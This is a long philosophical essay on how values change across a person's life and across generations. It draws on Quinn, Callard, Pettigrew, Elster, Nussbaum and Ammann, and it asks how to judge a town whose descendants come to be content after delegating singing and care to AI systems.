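Standard theories of rational choice forbid circular preferences like these, but Quinn thinks they are understandable. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his remark about the self-torturer that "most of us are like him in one way or another". One more bite of food won't make us look fatter, but many bites will. The same is true of cigarettes and lung cancer, or of pleasant idle moments and a wasted life.

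Quinn's remedy is for the man to use the trial weeks, before he starts, to find a setting where the pain is acceptable for the money, and to resolve to stop there. If he chooses 50, he ends up with $500,000 and mild discomfort.

When he reaches 50, he still prefers 51, and it is still available. Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that, under the prevailing theory of rational action, people must not give up something they would prefer to have, all things considered. By that theory, he should abandon his plan and move to 51, then move up again at every later setting.

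A defender of the plan can reply that the self-torturer knew from the beginning that he would prefer 51 when he got to 50, so this preference gives him no new reason to reconsider. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) examines three approaches to the puzzle, one of which is about when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Tenenbaum and Raffman instead appeal to "vague projects", which people do not complete at any definite moment. Keeping one's life reasonably free of pain seems to be such a project. No single step ruins it, but someone who takes every step will fail at it, so he has a reason to stop somewhere even if no particular place is uniquely right.

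One might also doubt that every step is worth taking. Suppose he would need $30 million to make up for the pain at setting 1,000. If the harms of the steps add up, the average step does him $30,000 worth of harm, three times what he is paid for it. Some steps must then be bad bargains, even though none feels like one. Anyone who holds that a step he can't feel does him no harm has to explain how such steps together leave him in agony.

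The town could copy Quinn's plan. The first generation might resolve that at least one child in five should learn to make a song unaided, and that the council should not buy a new music system if a school survey finds fewer. One in five is an arbitrary limit, as 50 is for the self-torturer, but having no limit leads to the end of the scale.

The plan would be harder to keep in the town, though. The self-torturer can try the high settings beforehand, and the pain gives him a reason to regret going too far. The town can't preview its fourth generation, which will have no regrets. His resolution also binds only himself, whereas the town's would bind grandchildren who may not care about songs. Whether it should bind them depends partly on whose values count.

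The self-torturer can also stop on his own, but if one family in the town refuses the systems, its daughter may still have nobody to sing with. *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) connects Quinn's puzzle with moral puzzles about acts that each do a tiny harm to many people. A family that orders a wedding song does something similar, because it takes away one chance for local singers to practise. Even people who see the total loss coming may therefore need an agreement with their neighbours to prevent it.

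### Aspiration

A plan to stop at some point protects what people already value. But people also work gradually towards values they do not yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Her example is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't give the full value of the music as her reason, because she doesn't see it yet. She may even have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, but chocolate can't be her only reason for taking the class, since she could buy some without it.

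In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that such a student has a special, provisional kind of reason, called a proleptic reason. The student acts for the sake of a value that she grasps only partly, knows that her grasp is defective and feels the need to improve it. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that a person can therefore act rationally with a mistaken idea of the good she is aiming at, provided she knows the idea may be mistaken.

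If Callard is right, Paul's couple may have more basis for their decision than the argument allows. They have usually spent months or years thinking about parenthood, reading and watching their friends, and the decision is one moment in a longer process of becoming parents.

Aspiration and drifting are both gradual, but an aspirant knows roughly which way she is going and works to get there. Other people can also judge her progress. DemystifySci's *Become your future self* quotes Callard's observation that at some point it becomes appropriate to tell the aspirant to try harder or to give up. Nobody could say this to the town's fourth generation about its way of life, because the townspeople were not trying to become anything.

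Callard's account has a gap at the beginning of the process, where she thinks rational criticism does not yet apply. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he has only a faint idea of something wonderful, and his teachers will tell him to try harder. A proleptic reason can make it rational to start, but it doesn't guarantee that the goal is worthwhile.

### Can a society aspire?

Callard's aspirant does the work herself and becomes the person who appreciates the result. In a society, one generation may do the work and another benefit from it. The children of reformers don't aspire to the values they grow up with, just as the town's children don't choose theirs.

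Even so, groups sometimes work for generations towards something none of their members fully grasps. Ben-Menahem describes how mathematicians worried for many centuries about Euclid's fifth postulate, an assumption about parallel lines that seemed less secure than his others, without knowing what a solution would look like. Eventually, at around the same time, several of them discovered geometries in which the postulate is false. This changed beliefs more than values, but it resembles aspiration in other ways. Each generation knew that its understanding was incomplete, taught the problem to the next and could tell whether a proposed proof worked.

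People who revive a language are an example closer to the town. Adults who can't speak it take classes and send their children to schools that teach it, often with only a partial idea of what speaking it will mean to them. They also argue about what they are reviving, as the dispute over Cornish spelling showed. These arguments may be a good sign, because they mean people still regard their idea of the goal as open to correction.

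So a society can probably aspire if enough of its members do and if it keeps the teachers and critics who can judge their progress. A vote is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The town that voted might have approved AI systems to have more time for mathematics or for one another, and then checked every few years with people who knew something about these things. If it voted only for convenience, it was not aspiring, because everyone already understood the good it was choosing.

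A girl in the fourth generation could still begin to make funeral songs. If she heard a recording of a great-grandmother's song, she might suspect that making one involved something she was missing, and try it herself. She would have a proleptic reason to try, but no living singer to tell her whether she was getting better.

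## By whose values should the changed future be judged?

A resolution to keep teaching some children to make songs would impose the values of the town's first generation on its descendants. Without such a resolution, the descendants may become people who don't mind the loss. The first generation would probably dislike how the fourth lives, but the fourth approves of it. Anyone who evaluates the town's future has to decide which generation's opinion to use.

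One could judge the changed future by the values people hold now, the values of the people who will live in it, the correct values if there are any, or some mixture of these.

### The values people hold now

Parfit describes a young Russian who signs away the land he will inherit so that his older self can't keep it. This ensures that his present values will prevail. Most readers sympathise with him, which seems to support judging the future by present values.

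But suppose the young man loves his estates and fears that he will become a socialist in middle age. He signs a document that stops him from ever giving the land away, and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. He is just as loyal to his present values as Parfit's young man, yet few people would want his wife to keep the promise. We probably sympathize with Parfit's young man because he plans to help the peasants, not because his ideals come first.

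Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a more ordinary version. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reports that Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money. She then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer the charities once she retires. If present values decide, Fernanda should commit her money to the portraits, but Burri thinks one could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Committing Fernando's money seems much less attractive in Pettigrew's earlier draft, where the retired Fernando wants to leave it to his children.

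Present values are an even worse guide when one generation binds another than when someone, like Fernando, binds only himself. A town that had made its values permanent in 1650 might have committed its descendants to witch trials.

A defender of present values could reply that these values need not be so narrow. Most parents want their children to live by their own values, so present values already include respect for later ones. Pettigrew considers a similar reply about individuals. He distinguishes what a person values at a given time, such as music or conformity, from the values the person should use to make decisions that affect other times. The reply assumes that later values should have some influence on such decisions, but it leaves open how much.

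The changed future could also be judged by the values people wish they had. Pettigrew's character Giang values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who has the balance right. The townspeople might likewise love convenience and wish they loved singing. Pettigrew accepts this approach for Giang but not as a general solution. Wishes about values often change along with the values, and a person whose wish conflicts with their values could just as rationally give up the wish. In a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that the idea deserves more than the three pages it gets.

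### The values of the people who will live then

In matters of taste, a person's later values are clearly the right ones to judge by. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, even when ordering on Monday. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he wouldn't want to, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. The reply is funny because he is judging future meals by his current tastes.

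One could judge every period only by how well life suits the values people hold at the time. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, a paper on well-being and changing attitudes, calls a view of this kind the satisfaction theory. The theory ignores what people think about other periods of their lives.

Pettigrew objects to the satisfaction theory with the case of Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel. She wants this the whole time she is writing, but she doesn't care for the writing itself and knows that she will stop caring about the achievement once the book exists. She will never have what she wants while she wants it, so the theory counts the whole project as worthless to her. Yet it can hardly be irrational to work towards something you value. An old singer in the town is in much the same position if she writes down her songs for great-grandchildren who won't care about them.

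Judging only by later values also makes it too easy to give up present ones, because it justifies any change, however drastic, to values that are slightly easier to satisfy. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one would happily stop valuing it for so small a gain. In the town, the same reasoning would support raising children to want only what the systems can supply.

Later people may also dislike whatever we choose. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer to be unmarried if they marry, and to be married if they don't. He concludes that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to whether choosing it is prudent. If he is right, we can assess the town's future without considering what its inhabitants would have thought of it if they had grown up as singers.

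### The correct values

Perhaps some values are simply correct. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band and now wants to study particle physics. On this view, she has changed her opinion about what is worth doing, much as she might about the age of a rock. We would then judge the future by our best estimate of the correct values, using other people's values as evidence. A councillor who thinks song-making is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1 should value it at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.

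Pettigrew finds this solution temptingly simple but rejects it because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts some such facts, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. But the solution also requires a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by how much. To evaluate the town, we would need to know exactly how many extra years of life make up for the end of funeral songs.

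This objection applies only to the idea of a complete scale of correct values. A more modest view is that some futures are bad whatever their inhabitants think, while many others are in fact neither better nor worse than one another. Burri's suggestion that morally better values deserve more weight fits this view. Even someone who believes in a complete scale would have to decide whether the fourth generation's contentment is evidence that songs matter little, or only a result of how its members grew up.

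### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew proposes a mixture. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and a decision about the person's life as a decision for the whole group. His Aggregate Utility Solution makes the value of an outcome a weighted sum of the utilities that the selves in that outcome assign to it, where a utility is a number for how strongly someone values something:

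U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

Here U₁(s) is the utility that the first self in outcome s assigns to s, and α₁ is that self's weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. If a choice could have several outcomes, the person compares the options by expected value, as in ordinary decision theory.

Aneri, for example, has to choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. If her past selves have no weight and her present self has weight α, then

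police = 3α + 10(1 − α)

conservation = 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

She should join the police if α, the weight she gives her present values, is below 5/7, even though she doesn't now want that career. She should not if α is above 5/7.

For the probabilities, Pettigrew uses only the person's present beliefs. Suppose one committee member has to decide for everyone. If she listens to the others and then relies on her own best estimate of the facts, they can't call her unfair, because they were all trying to get the facts right. But they can complain if she ignores their values and uses only her own. Pettigrew thinks a person's other selves would have the same complaint if the person decided by present values alone.

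His case for weighted averages, and against alternatives such as the median, runs roughly as follows:

1. A compromise between people who disagree has to differ from what some of them think, but it should not differ more than necessary.
2. The difference between two people's utilities is best measured as straight-line distance, as between points on a graph. Pettigrew derives this from five conditions, one of which is that a matter on which two people agree adds nothing to the distance between them.
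3. If a compromise is not a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every member of the group. If it is a weighted average, no alternative is closer to all of them.

Suppose three friends value the cinema and darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). A compromise of (6, 1) would be silly, because (6, 4) is closer to each friend's values. This is a reason to use a weighted average of their values, but not any particular one, so Aneri could still give her present self nine-tenths of the weight or none at all.

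### From selves to generations

Pettigrew mentions in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 blog post for Open for Debate, that changing values also raise problems for societies that try to shape humanity's far future. His formula is easy to extend to these cases by replacing selves with generations.

Suppose the present generation can keep its practices or delegate them to AI systems. It values keeping them at 10 and delegating them at 4. Each later generation values the way of life it grows up in, at 8 if its ancestors kept the practices and at 9 if they delegated them. If the present generation has weight w and the later ones share the rest, then

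keep = 10w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + 2w

delegate = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

Delegating wins if w is below 1/7. If every generation has the same weight, this happens once there are seven later generations.

| Later generations | Present generation's weight | Keep | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 9.00 | 6.50 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 8.50 | 7.75 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 8.29 | 8.29 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 8.25 | 8.38 |
| 40 | 1/41 | 8.05 | 8.88 |

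The present generation's scores for the two futures differ by 6, while each later generation's differ by only 1, so it takes six later generations to cancel out the present generation's objection and a seventh to outweigh it. If the later scores differed by only 0.01, it would take 601 generations, or about 15,000 years at 25 years each, which is short compared with how long humanity might last. With equal weights, present attachments, however strong, therefore make no difference to the verdict on a long enough future. That verdict depends on the scores of later people, whose values the choice itself helped to form.

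The weights in Pettigrew's formula add up to one, so the result is an average, and adding generations doesn't in itself raise it. Ord instead treats the value of the future as the area under a curve, so a thousand good generations are worth far more than ten. If delegating made the town last longer, this would count in favour of delegating under Pettigrew's formula only because it reduced the weight of the first generation's complaint.

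### Setting the weights

The weights need not be equal, and Burri objects that the formula gives little guidance without a way to choose them. The only fixed rule she finds is that they must add up to one, so Fernando can justify either decision by picking suitable weights. She does not think any other work in decision theory could do much better.

According to Burri, Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, because this guards against alienation and against abandoning one's values whenever others would be easier to satisfy. Suppose each generation in the example had 80% of the weight of the one before. The present generation would always have at least a fifth of the total weight, and keeping the practices would win however long the future was. If each had 90%, delegating would win once there were at least eleven later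 generations. And if no generation's weight ever fell below half of the present one's, delegating would win by the thirteenth later generation at the latest. Present attachments can therefore decide the verdict on a very long future only if the weight of later people shrinks towards zero.

Weighting by similarity is harder to defend for generations than for selves. A man who cares little about his old age mostly harms himself, whereas a generation that gives its descendants little weight neglects other people. The weighting also seems to beg the question. Descendants who delegate no longer share the first generation's love of songs, and for that reason they would count for less than descendants who keep the practices.

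Pettigrew also discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's objection to Parfit's defence of caring less about one's more distant future, which is that other people can exploit someone who does this. For example, a woman might care almost equally about the years ten and eleven years from now, and pay for a plan that favours the eleventh. When the tenth year arrives, it matters much more to her than the next, so she pays again to undo the plan. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational. The problem is worse for a town, because different people take over. One council could pay for singing lessons that the next pays to cancel, even if each gave its own generation the most weight in a perfectly consistent way.

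The first generation will also soon be in the past. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. If past values don't matter, the first generation's love of songs will stop mattering when its last member dies.

Pettigrew disagrees with Brandt. In his example, Roshni's grandmother put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. She hoped Roshni would go to university, but died before Roshni had decided. Roshni is slightly inclined not to go, and it seems quite reasonable for her to let her grandmother's hopes tip the balance. Pettigrew thinks Blandine may give weight to her musical past in the same way, since her earlier selves worked hard at school and she now benefits from it. The fourth generation in the town may also have reason to respect what its great-grandparents cared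 about, if their sacrifices made its comfortable life possible. One can doubt whether Blandine owes her earlier selves anything, but the great-grandparents are other people, as Roshni's grandmother was.

### Comparing values on one scale

The result in the example depends on whether the 9 really represents more value than the 8. If the people who delegate valued their way of life at 7.9 instead of 9, keeping the practices would be better over any length of time. But the 8 and the 9 come from people with different values, who live in different possible futures.

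Economists often measure how strongly someone values a thing by the risks they would take to get it. John Harsanyi gave the example of a person who risks their life escaping from a despotic government to go to university. This method can compare the values one person holds, but it doesn't put two people's values on the same scale. Similarly, we can't compare a reading of 9 on one thermometer with a reading of 8 on another without knowing whether both are in Celsius.

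Pettigrew reviews several ways to find a common scale. One is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But then Michael would value a lemon ice cream more each time he imagined a more horrible way for life to go, since the ice cream would be further from the worst thing he can imagine. The rule might also overvalue the fourth generation's life, which would score close to 1 if its members couldn't imagine anything much better.

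Harsanyi's solution was to imagine being each person in turn and decide which life one would rather have. This may be possible for close friends, but it is much less promising for lives that one can't judge without having lived them.

Pettigrew prefers to compare differences in how strongly a person values things. After some years in the police, Aneri might judge that she likes police work more than she used to, by as much as she used to like chocolate ice cream more than vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to put her earlier and later values on one scale. But she can make them only because she remembers her earlier values, and nobody in the fourth generation ever held the first generation's values.

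One could try to link the generations in a chain, with old people comparing their past and present values and their children comparing themselves with their parents. But small errors would build up. Nobody can measure how much people value their way of life to within 2%, and if each link overstated the later generation's values by even that much, a reported 9 in the seventh later generation would really be worth about 7.8, less than the 8 for keeping the practices.

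Where the scale starts also matters more when a choice affects who exists or what they value, as Pettigrew points out in a note. In a fixed group, if one member's scores are all 5 points too high, the ranking of the options doesn't change, because both gain equally. But in the town, an extra 5 points for the people who delegate would raise only the score for delegating.

This problem also limits the first argument for weighted averages, which shows how to find a compromise within one group. The group includes the first generation and its descendants, who sing if the town keeps its practices and don't if it delegates. The argument applies to each of these two possible groups separately, and gives no reason why a higher average in one would make that future better than the other. Aneri faces a milder form of the same problem, because both of her possible futures belong to the same woman, while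 the two possible towns have almost nobody in common after forty generations.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that we risk incoherence if we hold both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us. Suppose the singing descendants would hate to live with AI carers, and the others would be bored by singing. Judged by the strength of their desires, delegation looks better, by 9 to 8. But the singers prefer their own lives to the lives that score 9, so by their preferences delegation would be worse for them.

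Finally, Pettigrew requires the outcomes to include everything that any of the selves ever cares about, because he thinks the ranking of options could otherwise depend on how detailed the outcomes are. Aneri can probably list most of what she will care about as a police officer, but the first generation cannot list what people will care about seven generations later.

### Approval that the choice creates

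Later generations could approve of almost anything if they grew up with it. Pettigrew's case of Deborah shows why such approval can be a poor guide. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love that particular child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. She would then almost certainly approve of her decision, but that is hardly a reason to become pregnant now.

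The fourth generation's approval resembles Deborah's, because the choice would produce it whether or not the choice was good. But each new generation in the town adds its approval, whereas Deborah's life has only one such mother to take into account.

People could also create such approval on purpose, and with equal weights the formula favors whoever shapes later values most thoroughly. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, argues that most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences people can choose, and that people may become able to choose their children's preferences too. Suppose the council had the AI tutors teach children to love their way of life, which raised the later score for delegating from 9 to 10. Delegating would then win from the fourth later generation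 on instead of the seventh. Singing teachers could likewise raise the later score for keeping the practices from 8 to 10, and keeping them would then win however long the future lasted.

Refusing to count any values that a choice has helped to form would exclude too much, because almost everyone's values depend partly on other people's choices. The first generation, for example, loves songs because its parents chose to teach it those songs. If only some later values should count, the difference must lie in how people came to hold them.

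## When is a change of values growth, and when is it corruption?

People's values change as they grow up, marry, read and move to new places, and most of these changes are harmless or good. But some changes, such as those a cult brings about, seem to wrong the person even if she ends up happy. The simplest way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask the people who changed. If they approve, the change was growth, and if they regret it, something went wrong. The town passes this test easily, because the fourth generation likes the way it lives.

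### Approval after the fact

The best-known version of this test concerns nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people towards one option without forbidding the others, such as listing salads first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that this test works well when people already know what they want. For example, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get.

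The test is less useful when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and covers little. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, her default plan is expensive and covers a lot, and she doesn't want to switch from that one either. Both defaults pass the test, so her approval can't show which is better for her. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing choices, where people might be happy whatever they chose.

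In such cases, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He still thinks later approval helps rule things out, since a nudge towards salad fails if people hate the salad. But he also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has been tortured into loving Big Brother and his torturers could truthfully report that he approved.

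Telling people how someone changed them doesn't solve the problem. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child against their wishes. The new parent comes to love the child and, on learning what the government did, is glad the government did it. The government was still wrong to manipulate the parent, even though the parent may be right to be glad of the child.

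Pettigrew also asks when people have to endorse their values for those values to count as their own. If endorsing them while holding them is enough, an addict's cravings may count. If people must have endorsed them beforehand, the values of many new parents don't count.

### Asking before and after

We could instead require approval both before and after the change. This rules out the forced adoption, but Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) shows that it still allows other bad nudges. His example is someone who slightly prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but who would value life in general much less afterward.

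| | Value of staying child-free | Value of parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

A nudge towards adoption passes the repaired test, but it leaves the person with a life they value at 12 when they could have kept one they valued at 120.

Pettigrew's solution is to apply his weighted average to nudges. Suppose this person gives their present self three-quarters of the weight and their later self a quarter. Then

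parenthood = ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

child-free = ¾ × 120 + ¼ × 120 = 120

and the nudge fails. In a second case, someone values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12. On Pettigrew's test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted averages before and after it both favour it, so this one passes.

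The new test still favours whoever is best at shaping later values. With these weights, the nudge passes whenever the later self would value parenthood at more than 24.

Pettigrew has two safeguards against this. People set their own weights, and may give none to a later self with abhorrent values. If someone has not yet settled on any weights, the government needs strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour the nudge before it nudges them. Without that condition, he thinks, a powerful institution would be shaping its citizens' ends, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He concedes that the necessary knowledge is hard to get.

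The test works better for the singer in the one-year town than for the original town. The singer is one person with two sets of values, whereas in the original town the weights would have to cover other people.

### Sour grapes

Approval can also be suspect when nobody set out to produce it. In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983), uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who think society should satisfy people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he is denied the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them only because he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for denying him the grapes. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when they form by adjusting to what is available.

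Some adjustment is healthy. A footballer who loses the use of her legs may take up chess and come to love it. Elster approves of such "character planning", in which people knowingly fit their wants to their limits. But Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never explains how this differs from the fox's change. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, because people also become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy.

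Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what explains them. The fox could hardly think "I call these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still believe they are sour. The footballer, by contrast, can say exactly why she took up chess and enjoy it as much as before.

By this standard, a singer in the town's second generation who can't find anyone to sing with, and decides that songs were always overrated, is like the fox. People in the fourth generation are different because they never wanted to make songs and so had no disappointment to soothe. They could cheerfully agree that they don't care about composing because they grew up among people who didn't compose. But as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out, Elster describes only one kind of adaptation.

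Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her cases are closer to the fourth generation. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in India where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, or even seem to think that anyone was wronging her, because she took this to be how things were and would be. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they became much less content.

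Critics reply that it is disrespectful to call a contented woman's preferences defective. Jayamma knew her employer better than a visiting philosopher did, and may have judged protest a waste of energy. Calling preferences defective is also politically dangerous, because officials who can dismiss what poor people say they want can just as easily dismiss their objections to the officials' plans.

This is a good reason to be careful about what we criticise. People can put up with low pay without preferring it, so we can respect how Jayamma dealt with her options and still condemn the options. Offering her equal pay is the respectful way to find out whether she would like it. Similarly, the town's council could pay for a teacher of song-making and see how many people were still attending after a year. If almost nobody was, that would be some evidence that the inhabitants had lost little, though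 a year may be too short to learn what composing is like.

The comparison with Jayamma fails in an important way, because nearly everyone can see that her wages were unfair without first deciding whether her preferences were adaptive. In the town, by contrast, nothing else is obviously wrong, so anyone who calls the fourth generation's contentment adaptive must already believe that making songs is worth wanting.

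### The reflexivity problem

In June 2026, Sahoo called a similar worry about whole cultures "the reflexivity problem". This worry underlies the claim that cultural displacement is self-concealing. If culture forms the preferences by which people would notice its loss, public consultations, boycotts and elections are not enough to protect it, because they work only when people notice the loss. Sahoo concludes that protection has to be in place before the loss happens.

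But every upbringing forms the standards people later use to judge it. People today condemn slavery partly because they grew up among others who do. If the argument proved that the fourth generation's values were corrupt, it would prove the same of everyone's.

It does support a weaker conclusion about evidence. Suppose people who grow up with a new way of life have a 95% chance of approving of it if it is good, and a 90% chance if it is bad. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then learns that people approve, should raise the probability that it is good only to

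0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Approval from people who would have approved anyway is worth very little. But this doesn't make it evidence of a loss.

People's approval of their own way of life is weaker evidence that it is good the more thoroughly their culture shapes its own critics. But upbringing often fails to produce approval. Many abolitionists grew up in societies that accepted slavery, and the women in Andhra Pradesh objected to their conditions once they had learned more about them. If people had only a 30% chance of approving of a bad way of life, their approval would raise the probability that it was good from 50% to 76%. Sahoo gives some reason to expect AI to make approval less informative, since it may replace the people we argue with about our values, such as an aunt who thinks her niece is wasting her life.

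Sahoo defines "memetic capture" as a process in which AI systems displace people from making, choosing and passing on culture, so that culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can't recognise what has happened. The last condition makes capture hard to establish, because a lack of complaints could mean either that the culture is captured or that it is fine. Sahoo proposes measuring people's influence on culture directly, for instance by the share of their social time they spend with other people instead of AI. This measure would show that something had changed, but not that it had changed for the worse.

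### How the change came about

One response is to judge the change by how people acquired their new values, not by whether those values are better. Nora Ammann, who has written about what she calls the value change problem, compares this to political legitimacy. A government can hold power legitimately and still govern badly, and a person can likewise acquire silly values in an acceptable way.

Ammann illustrates the difference with three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks going to concerts until he starts to enjoy them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a recommendation system suggests, which includes a great many jazz videos. All three end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't be what is wrong with Elsa's case.

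Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have gone home at any time, while the cult worked to keep Elsa from leaving. Finley is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the system exists partly to make money and may encourage compulsive watching.

Ammann offers this as a starting point, and it can't be a strict rule. Parenthood can't be undone, yet most people who choose it have not been corrupted. Children don't direct their upbringing either, so it is fairer to ask whether they can revise what they learned once they are adults. She also thinks preventing legitimate changes of values can be a serious wrong. A first generation that made its descendants unable to care about anything but songs would have wronged them, even if every song was beautiful.

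Another test is whether people would have accepted the change beforehand if they had known how it worked. Elsa would presumably have refused to join if she had known about the drugs. But people also refuse for bad reasons. An American segregationist in 1950 might have opposed integrated schools because he knew exactly how sharing a classroom with black children would change his grandchildren's minds. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of corruption when the person objects to the method rather than the result.

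One might also require that people changed their minds for reasons. This would exclude changes caused by drugs and subliminal messages, but we can't require that the person fully understand the reasons in advance, because someone like Daniel doesn't have such reasons yet. Reasons also aren't enough, since the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgement could give reasons for leniency or for severity, depending on its instructions. Reasons are a better sign of growth when whoever gives them would have said something different if the facts had been different.

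Finally, the fact that someone profited from steering a change is not by itself a sign of corruption. *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AI systems that openly promote odd values without seizing power. For example, a system that favoured red vertical stripes near the letter X could put them in an emoji that people enjoyed using. The post describes a similar case as apparently good for both sides. A music teacher likewise earns a living from other people's love of music. It is more worrying if whoever steers the change would have done so even if it harmed people, as a company might if it earned more for every hour they spent watching.

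### Value capture

Values can also become worse without anyone manipulating or deceiving the person who holds them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way this happens value capture. A person starts with a rich but rather vague value, such as being healthy. She then enters a setting that offers a simple version of it, usually a number, and starts to base her decisions on the number. For example, she buys a watch to help her exercise, and a year later she is pacing around the kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps. Similarly, students who came to university to learn may end up caring mainly about their average grade.

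Numbers help people compare things that are otherwise hard to compare. The danger, in Nguyen's account, is that people look for what they value, so someone who values a number notices less of what it leaves out. A student who chooses only courses with easy marks may never take the one that would have shown her what she was missing. Value capture therefore makes it harder for people to discover that their values have become too narrow.

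Ammann thinks AI could strengthen this effect. A manager who reads job applications by hand may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. A system that scores applications by fixed criteria will find the best matches faster, but nobody will read the application that might have changed the criteria. The outcome depends on how people set up the system, and Ammann also allows that AI could help people reflect on their values. For example, an assistant that pointed out unusual candidates would help the manager reconsider what the firm is looking for.

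Something like this could easily have happened in the town. Its inhabitants live longer and report more satisfaction, and both are easy to measure. A council that chose its systems by these figures could have shown good results at every election. But it would have had no measure of whether a boy knew what to say to a grieving friend, and after a few decades it might have stopped considering the question.

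### The tests applied to the town

The table is based on the assumptions that the first generation in the original town would have disliked the final result, and that the first generation in the town that voted understood what it was voting for.

| Test | Original town | Voted town |
|---|---|---|
| Do people approve afterwards? | Yes | Yes |
| Would people have approved both before and after? | No | Yes |
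| Would the first generation have accepted the change if it had known how it worked? | Each step, but not the whole | Yes |
| Did people have reasons for changing their values? | No, only reasons for buying each system | The voters did, but their descendants simply grew up with the result |
| Could people stop or reverse the change? | Easily at first, but hardly once the last teachers had died | The same, unless the voters kept some teachers |
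| Would someone have steered the change even if it did harm? | Depends on who sold the systems | Depends on that and on who paid for the campaign |
| Can people still notice what they have stopped measuring? | Probably not | Probably not, unless the voters planned for it |

The vote matters most for the tests that concern the first generation, but it makes no difference to how the fourth generation came by its values. A girl born in the town that voted learned to be content with AI carers and machine-made songs in the same way as a girl born in the original town, and neither had a vote. If what matters is whether people direct the changes in their own values, a vote by the first girl's great-grandparents does not mean that she directed the changes in hers.

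Sahoo sees a related difficulty in the proposal to give citizens' assemblies binding authority over how AI is used in culture. An assembly might legitimately choose to hand more of its culture to AI systems. Sahoo would respect that choice but keep the means of changing course later, and admits that this leaves a tension. To keep those means in the town, each generation would have to pay for a few people who could still teach, nurse and compose, and for regular reviews in which they could tell everyone else what the satisfaction figures left out. These arrangements would give later generations a way to disagree with the first generation's vote for the change. Without them, the vote would still be a legitimate choice for the first generation, but its descendants would have little chance to make their own.

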